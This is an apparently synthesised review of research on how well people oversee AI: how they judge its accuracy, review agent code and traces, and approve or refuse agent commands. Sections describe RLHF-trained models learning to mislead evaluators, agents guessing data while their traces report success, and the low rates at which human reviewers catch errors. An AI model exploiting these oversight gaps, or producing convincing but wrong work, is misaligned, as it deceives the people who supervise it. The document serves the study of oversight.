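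perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The weight λ ranges from 0, for someone who does not project human difficulty onto the AI, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on human difficulty. If 80 per cent of people fail a problem but the AI fails it only 20 per cent of the time, a person with a λ of 0.5 will expect the AI to fail it 50 per cent of the time.

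Projection also affects what people learn from errors. Suppose a user thinks that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects it to fail this often:

| | Problem most people solve | Problem most people miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI fails | 4% | 20% |
| Weak AI fails | 20% | 60% |

A weak AI is five times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy problem, so after one such failure the user is 83 per cent sure that the AI is weak. After a failure on the hard problem, the user is 75 per cent sure of this. Solving the hard problem makes the user 67 per cent sure that the AI is strong, while solving the easy one makes the user only 55 per cent sure. This reasoning is sound if the AI behaves as in the table. If it fails equally often on both kinds of problem, failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, and the user overreacts to the easy failure.

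Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of the problems, and its success did not correlate with how difficult people found them. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. The average estimate, 80 per cent, was almost exactly right, but people expected about 90 per cent on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. A supervisor with these beliefs would estimate the overall error rate accurately but still misdirect their checking, because about a fifth of the answers to easy problems were wrong too.

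These people estimated the model's accuracy correctly on average, whereas Steyvers's readers greatly overestimated the accuracy of the same family of models. The readers had seen persuasive explanations, and the model often had low confidence in its answers to their questions. An expectation of around 80 per cent accuracy is about right for the first set of questions but far too high for the set Steyvers used.

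About 800 participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one further problem, and then revised an estimate. As the model predicts, a failure lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy for humans than if it was hard, by about 5 points in the researchers' regressions, and a success raised them more if the problem was hard, by about 13 points.

Someone who ranks every agent on one scale of ability will tend to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between an AI and a human on two sets of problems, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy set (78 per cent right, against the AI's 66), and the AI did better on the hard set (66 per cent, against 23 for humans). When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34 per cent of participants ended up choosing it for both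 sets, compared with 15 per cent when the experimenters presented it as a "black box". *Human Learning about AI* treats this as a sign that a humanlike appearance encourages projection. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites other research with similar findings, which shows that people often decide outright that a language model can or cannot do something, and treat AI as a single intelligence even when shown evidence against it.

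Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment in which they showed about 900 current or expecting parents some mistakes made by a real chatbot that answers parenting questions. All of the answers were equally useless, but some were understandable misreadings of the question and others were absurd. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, or it might recommend a baby food. Parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80 per cent further after absurd mistakes than after understandable ones. At the end, 39 per cent of the parents who had seen absurd mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen understandable ones. The first group was also less likely to use the chatbot later (1.3 per cent compared with 3.3 per cent), but that is a difference of only about nine people.

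The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues seems to contradict all this. People bid less to use an AI diagram tool the more errors they had seen it make. Some of the 577 participants saw errors on the simplest of the ten diagrams it attempted, and others saw errors on the most complex. The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to do more damage, as easy errors had done with older aids. But the two groups' average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

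One likely reason is that participants saw the tool's whole record. Anyone who saw it fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, and people who project human difficulty onto AI would count those successes strongly in its favour. In the table above, a strong AI has a 3.2 per cent chance of failing the easy problem and solving the hard one (0.04 × 0.80), and a weak AI has an 8 per cent chance. The chances of the opposite result are 19.2 and 48 per cent. The weak AI is two and a half times as likely to produce either result, so the user should reach the same conclusion from both. The table's figures follow the Rasch model, the simplest standard model of test scores, in which only the number of problems solved matters. People who project would therefore have had no reason to bid less after easy errors. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, people saw a single success or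 failure before revising their estimates, with nothing to offset it.

Bids are also an insensitive measure. They fell by only 6 cents when the success rate that participants had seen dropped from 90 to 50 per cent, or about 0.15 cents per percentage point. At that rate, the 5-point difference that Dreyfuss and Raux found between easy and hard failures would change a bid by less than a cent, and Anthis and colleagues had designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents. In their questionnaire, however, participants' ratings of how much AI helps them fell slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones.

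How closely people follow AI may also affect how they respond to errors. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. In the group that saw five easy errors, they bid 9 cents less than people who did so daily or weekly. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. People who have often heard of chatbots failing at simple things may no longer find such errors informative.

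An average can also hide opposite reactions. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops would need, or to leave the prediction to an AI. Participants had a simple rule for one crop and had to learn about the other by trial and error. When the AI was excellent on the crop they understood but made systematic errors on the other, participants relied on it less for the crop they understood. When it made errors on the crop they understood, participants relied on it more for the other. Neither reaction was justified, because the AI's performance on one crop did not predict its performance on the other.

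### Learning to read stated confidence

If wording is a poor guide, a model can state its confidence as a number. The number may be wrong, but perhaps people can learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10 per cent. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant met one of four versions of it:

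| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned quickly to discount an overconfident AI, recognising 38 per cent of its errors at the start and 81 per cent by the end. The reversed version was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of participants in that condition were still right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other conditions.

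Li and Steyvers explain the learning with an extension of the delta rule. A person turns the AI's stated confidence c into a belief v that the AI is right:

ln[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c/(1 − c)]

The number b is general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight the person gives to its stated confidence. After each trial the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

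new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × ln[c/(1 − c)]

In the fitted model, participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. A person with these values would expect the AI to be right 65 per cent of the time when it reports 50 per cent confidence, 89 per cent of the time when it reports 90, and 29 per cent of the time when it reports 10. If the AI then reports 90 per cent confidence and is wrong, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30, given a learning rate α of 0.2 for both. The person's belief in answers at 90 per cent confidence drops from 89 to 75 per cent, while belief in answers at 10 per cent confidence rises from 29 to 44. This one confident error makes the person trust the AI less and pay less attention to its confidence. If such errors continue, w can become negative, and the person then treats high confidence as a sign that the AI is wrong. Participants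 who mastered the reversed AI ended with an average w of about −2. For those who did not, it was close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to interpret it in reverse.

The experiment made learning easy. Feedback was immediate, and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of 4, so an ideal reader would have been right 97 per cent of the time. The language models in the earlier study by Steyvers and colleagues had a d′ of about 1. With a signal that weak and half of the answers wrong, even an ideal reader would judge only about 69 per cent of answers correctly, and people would need many more trials to learn how to interpret the signal.

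The bias in a language model's confidence also changes with the difficulty of the task. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who learned from easy questions to accept a model's confidence, or to adjust it slightly upward, would overestimate its accuracy on hard questions.

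### Surveys of developers and the public

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, but they usually concern answers that no one has checked. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes a survey of more than 49,000 developers, in which use of AI tools had risen while trust had fallen. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it, with only 3 per cent trusting it highly. The developers did not estimate an error rate, and no one measured how often their tools were wrong, so these figures cannot show whether their distrust was excessive, justified or too mild.

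The same is true of *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), although its questions come closer to the two beliefs that matter for supervision. It asked people how accurate they find chatbots' answers and how confident they are in their own ability to judge that accuracy. Their views of AI's reliability were mixed and leaned slightly positive. The survey also asked about habits, such as whether people often double-check answers or assume they are accurate until proven otherwise.

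People's reports of their own habits may also be inaccurate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33 per cent of a set of simple tasks, but people given the choice used it on 47 per cent. Nobody has shown that reports of checking are off by a similar amount, but people have a reason to overstate how much they check because they know they ought to do it.

Surveys that ask people about the errors they have encountered leave out the errors they did not notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 per cent of participants said they had experienced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), 18 per cent said they had not, and 14 per cent were unsure. Those who said they had not may have received accurate answers or may have believed false ones. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't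 rule out being affected". More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations recognised them by the poor quality of the content, which does not help people detect false statements that are well written.

Researchers have paired two surveys with tests of the systems themselves. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university with its own chatbot, built on a commercial model. The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT reported fewer hallucinations from the university's. The researchers had predicted this, because the university's logo might make people less critical and because the campus chatbot's warning about false information appeared only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT's is always on the screen. If these factors explain the result, users may have overlooked more of the campus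 chatbot's false statements rather than encountered fewer. The researchers also tested both systems on benchmark questions to see whether a real difference in hallucinations could help explain the survey responses. Even a clear benchmark result would leave some doubt, since the hallucination rates in users' own conversations could differ.

The other comparison concerns news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested four AI assistants with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, and found that 45 per cent of answers had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Researchers surveyed 2,000 UK adults in May 2025 for the BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News*. The EBU and BBC report that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Complete trust is hard to reconcile with a 45 per cent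 rate of significant issues, although the two figures measure different things. The 45 per cent includes faults in sourcing and missing context as well as wrong facts, and many people who say they "completely trust" a product would probably still expect an occasional mistake.

Technical workers estimate much larger gains from AI than anyone has measured. In early 2026 the research group METR surveyed 349 of them, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) doubts that gains are as large as respondents reported. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the result of an earlier METR experiment.

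In that experiment, a parallel case of people misjudging their own AI-assisted work, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself, which it suspected might not hold elsewhere. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, developers from the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both ranges of uncertainty include no change. In its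 February update, METR (2026) calls these results unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but it has no trustworthy measurement of how much, so it cannot check the threefold gain that its survey respondents reported.

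## Experiments on reviewing an agent's finished work

People who receive finished code from an agent are better able to check it than readers of a chatbot's answer, who often have no way to test it. They can run the code on examples, read it line by line and compare it with the specification. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people use these checks when nothing warns them that the code is wrong.

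### Code that passes its checks

The study had 36 participants, of whom 6 were beginners in Python, 23 were intermediate and 7 were advanced. Each completed six short tasks, such as merging timetables or adding up members' charges. For each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, which the agent put straight into the file. Participants could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they could submit the code, it had to pass a set of tests whose contents they could not see. The instructions included a warning that these tests covered only basic functionality.

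The researchers controlled the agent's first version. In the correct condition, it met all the requirements. In the silent-defect condition, it violated one requirement but passed the tests. In the visible-failure condition, it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Each participant did three tasks, one in each condition, saw the results for those solutions, and then did new tasks with the conditions in the same order.

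One outcome went unrecorded. Participants resolved 28 of the remaining 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. Success also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants resolved the easiest one, but one of 12 resolved the hardest, in which the agent's code merged two classes if one began at the exact moment the other ended.

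The overall rate might therefore have been quite different with another six defects. It may also be higher than in ordinary work, because two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Low effort may have reduced it, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. The study does not report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so it is hard to separate their skill from their tendency to suspect faults.

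### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the function had to work out what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds as well. Here is how it would perform on three tests, with invented amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
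| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. The faulty code handles cancelled charges correctly, so the second test misses the defect even though it looks like a careful check of an unusual case. To succeed by testing, a reviewer has to think of refunds, try one, realise the result is wrong, and repair the code. A reviewer can also find the defect by reading the code.

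Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 reviews of silent defects through these stages:

| What the participant did | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
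| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done more than the required minimum, so a manager who looked only at whether reviewers ran extra checks would miss most of the failures. The most common failure was a check that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In nine failures, the participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it or failed to repair it. The detection rate was 39 per cent, or about 45 per cent if recognising a defect without repairing it counts as detection.

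Participants improved from 10 defects out of 36 in the first round to 18 out of 35 in the second. About nine in ten made extra checks in each round, but in the second round their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Of the participants who produced evidence of a defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increases in recognising and resolving defects were statistically clear, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

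Practice and the results that participants saw between rounds may each explain some of this improvement. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to have gone well, said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Developers seldom see such results for code they have approved unless somebody audits it.

### Confidence and thoroughness

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. These ratings measure what Dissanayake and colleagues call perceived oversight. They distinguish it from behavioural oversight, which is what a person visibly does to evaluate the work, such as reading code or running tests, and from effective oversight, which is whether the person finds and fixes the planted defect.

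Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their oversight was effective. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They were only slightly more confident when they succeeded, averaging 4.30 after successes and 4.12 after failures in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. A team that rechecked every solution rated 3 or lower would have caught only nine of the 43 failures for re-examination. Seeing the first-round results did not clearly change participants' confidence. Their average on the silent-defect tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

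A larger experiment found the same pattern with a more limited task. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers ten functions each. Every function came with an assertion, which is a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. A language model had written the assertions, and half of them were wrong. For example, if a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together, a wrong assertion might compare only numbers with different values, and so reject a correct result for a list containing the same number twice.

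The programmers recognised 49 per cent of the incorrect assertions as incorrect and wrongly judged 26 per cent of the correct ones to be incorrect, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. In *Looks Fine to Me*, these averaged 4.14 when participants resolved a silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people seem to use the scale differently. Participants who generally rated themselves high did not clearly spend more time or run more checks than those who rated themselves low. A reviewer could therefore treat an unusually low self-rating as a reason to look again, but a manager could not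 use the ratings to rank the members of a team.

Finding a bug can make people feel that they have been thorough, which may explain part of the link between rated thoroughness and success. It cannot fully explain the ratings, because across all the tasks, including those with correct code, people rated themselves somewhat more thorough when they took longer or ran the code more often than they usually did.

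Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed to. The longer figure includes the time it took to repair the code, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have prevented the failures. The share of time participants spent not typing is a better clue. It was 62 per cent in successful reviews and 43 per cent in failed ones, and participants may have been reading and thinking during that time. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

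### After a visible failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came directly after a visible failure by the agent, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check more carefully again and that a single success may be enough for this effect to fade, although they call the evidence preliminary.

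The samples are very small. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. The 95 per cent intervals run from 31 to 69 per cent for the 24 tasks and from 2 to 38 per cent for the 11, and they would be wider if they allowed for people doing more than one task. In a test that treated each participant as a unit, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was 4.6 per cent, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold.

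The explanation that renewed scrutiny simply wore off also doesn't fit the results. If it had, the rate after a correct task should have returned to about 39 per cent, the share of silent defects that participants resolved before the visible failure in the same round. Instead, it dropped to 9 per cent. The rise from 39 to 50 per cent is modest, so most of the contrast comes from six people who did unusually badly. The 39 per cent figure is also an imperfect baseline, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

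### A clearer display of an agent's steps

When an agent has put together an answer from web pages, reviewers usually have to rely on its trace because they cannot run the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested different ways of displaying a trace in three studies, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Its usual display shows the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions, alongside screenshots.

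In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve ticket price calculations. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the ticket calculations, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Many people found the trace long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

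The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement met. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases (39 per cent) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52 per cent) with the cited summary and 15 of 23 (65 per cent) with the specification. Each display came with its own two wrong answers, so some of the difference may be due to the answers. Participants spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the cited summary.

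For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. Their accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the old display and 77.1 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

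The paper does not give detection and false-alarm rates, but its other results are detailed enough to calculate them. With the new display, participants made 37 correct judgments. The results show no case in which they rejected a correct answer, so they accepted all 24 correct answers and must have caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones. With the old display, they made 35 correct judgments. If they rejected b correct answers, they must have caught 11 + b wrong ones. Only b = 2 reproduces the reported average confidence of 4.17 out of 7:

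(13 × 3.54 + 11 × 3.64 + 2 × 1.50 + 22 × 5.05)/48 = 4.17

The numbers in brackets are the average confidence for errors caught, errors missed, false alarms and correct acceptances, each multiplied by the number of cases. The same counts also reproduce the reported average times for both displays. The first two rows of this table come from the calculation, and the rest from the paper:

| | Old display | New display |
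|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants detected 54 per cent of the errors with each display, and the small gain in accuracy with the new one came entirely from two fewer false alarms. They flagged 15 of 48 answers (31 per cent) as wrong with the old display and 13 (27 per cent) with the new one, when 50 per cent were actually wrong.

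The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so rechecking their least confident approvals would probably have caught some of the missed errors. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The size of the change is very uncertain, because there were only 11 missed errors per display, and the 95 per cent interval ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

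The ticks may have contributed. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the new display showed a green tick beside it. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain. Participants caught errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 before, though this difference could also be due to chance.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

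Participants in the second study often explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". Judging an answer this way tests the agent's plan but not how well the agent carried it out. An agent that calculates the cost of aquarium tickets might open the aquarium's website, look up the prices, multiply by the number of visits and compare the total with the cost of annual passes. The list of steps looks much the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it.

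A process that looks reasonable is weaker evidence of a correct answer when wrong answers often come with one too. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 90 per cent of the correct answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise a reviewer's confidence in the answer only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the reviewer assumes that just 20 per cent of wrong answers look this good, their confidence will rise to 82 per cent. That assumption may be fair for a colleague who does careless work and describes it poorly, but language models can describe faulty work fluently.

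A description of the process is especially unhelpful when the error is something the agent failed to do. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section, so reviewers had to notice a missing step. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that people are bad at this. Each of 800 participants read an AI's judgment of a moral situation and its reasoning, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants detected 69 per cent of planted contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of omissions. They also reported errors in 16 per cent of sound explanations. A confident tone reduced the odds of detecting an error by about 40 per cent compared with a neutral one. Moral judgments are very different from web searches, but the study also found that omissions were the most common flaw in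 the ordinary reasoning of six AI models.

The participants who agreed most with the AI's verdict trusted it most and were less likely to report a flaw. This correlation does not show whether agreement made people less critical or finding a flaw made them disagree, though both are plausible.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested which kinds of explanation help people who cannot check an answer themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation, and the published accuracy figures imply these rates:

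| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 47% | 39% |
| Full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, which seems too harsh on the traces. People who saw traces accepted many more of the correct answers and hardly any more of the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy of 60 per cent matched that of people who saw arguments for and against. But the traces did not help people detect errors, which is what a supervisor most needs to do. Arguments for and against gave the highest detection rate, although with so few participants the differences in detection rate could be due to chance.

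Explanations did not improve the programmers' overall accuracy in the assertion study either. Kaufman and Murali showed most of the assertions with a comment describing them in plain English, sometimes inaccurately, and the rest without one. Inaccurate comments lowered the odds of a correct judgment by about 40 per cent compared with accurate ones, but raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25.

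### Training on human approval

If reviewers prefer work that looks right, training a model to win their approval could make its errors harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this before either study of agents. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

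Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. For the stories, they used two versions of the rating model, one built for the task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

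Training made people approve the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators made more mistakes, and above all they missed more errors:

| Task | Wrong judgments, before → after training | Errors missed, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general ratings | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
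| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending more time on them and writing more tests. But its faulty programs often passed all of those tests, whereas faulty programs from the untrained model usually failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

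A later reanalysis from ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on the cause of these results. It found that the training software had cut the stories so short that nearly nine in ten no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The rating model did not receive the stories. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answers, so training could reward little except sounding right.

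The reanalysis repeated the training with general ratings, using full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When it used shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose, as it had in the original set-up. The original team defended the missing stories as realistic, since people with little time cannot check long texts either. The fault was less severe in the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has repeated that training with the fault fixed.

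The reanalysis did not repeat the human evaluations or dispute that evaluators missed more of the errors in these outputs. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore still good evidence that wrong work can become much more convincing without becoming any more accurate, but weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the effect and object to the way the experiment produced it.

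*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument that does not depend on this experiment. It argues that training AI safety research agents on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose that a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones in 1,000 outputs, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, or 62 errors in total. If training removes three-quarters of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, 55 errors remain, of which reviewers catch 21 or 22. Their detection rate has fallen from 62 to 39 per cent, although they are as skilled as before.

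In this example the model has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers (about 33 instead of 38). But the number of errors they catch has fallen by almost two-thirds, while the total number of errors has fallen by less than half. Reviewers who judge the model by the errors they catch will therefore overestimate its improvement, and may start to check its work less closely.

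## Experiments on approving actions and correcting AI decisions

Participants who reviewed finished code or an agent's answers usually had several minutes for each item. Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time may see dozens of requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to do other work. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people in roughly this position refuse a dangerous request.

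### One dangerous command

A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

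The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 12 to 16). Anthropic compared them with its classifier, the second model that now checks actions by default in Claude Code. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Still, the research on rare targets gives reason to expect such a fall.

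If supervisors caught 5 per cent of errors, finding none in 100 actions would rule out only error rates above about 59 per cent.

### Two checkers with related misses

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Those two figures and the totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
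|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If testers and the classifier had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some commands were probably harder for both people and models to recognise as dangerous.

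Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. If their failures had been independent, as Radpour's projection for laboratory hazards assumed, they would have caught 90.5 per cent. The testers' detection rate was so low that they could add little in either case.

We can also use the experiment to check capture–recapture, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The formula gives an estimate of 143 × 937/137, or 978, which is 7 per cent too low. The estimate is this close mainly because one of the two checkers found nearly all the dangerous commands.

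### What the refusal rate leaves out

To work out the testers' sensitivity, one would also need their false-alarm rate, which Anthropic does not report. It does report that ordinary users of Claude Code refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers had refused harmless prompts at that rate, the usual formulas would give

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −[z(0.136) + z(0.03)]/2 ≈ 1.5

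These values describe a reviewer who can barely tell the two kinds of command apart and is very reluctant to refuse anything. Becoming more suspicious would not be enough to solve the problem, because with a d′ of 0.8 the reviewer would have to refuse about 22 per cent of the harmless commands to catch half of the dangerous ones.

However, the calculation is only an illustration, because one rate comes from testers and the other from ordinary users. The testers may have refused harmless prompts more or less often than the users did. If they refused 10 per cent of them, d′ was only about 0.2. Some of the users' refusals were also justified and should not count as false alarms. If half were justified, and the testers behaved like the users, the false-alarm rate was about 1.5 per cent and d′ about 1.1.

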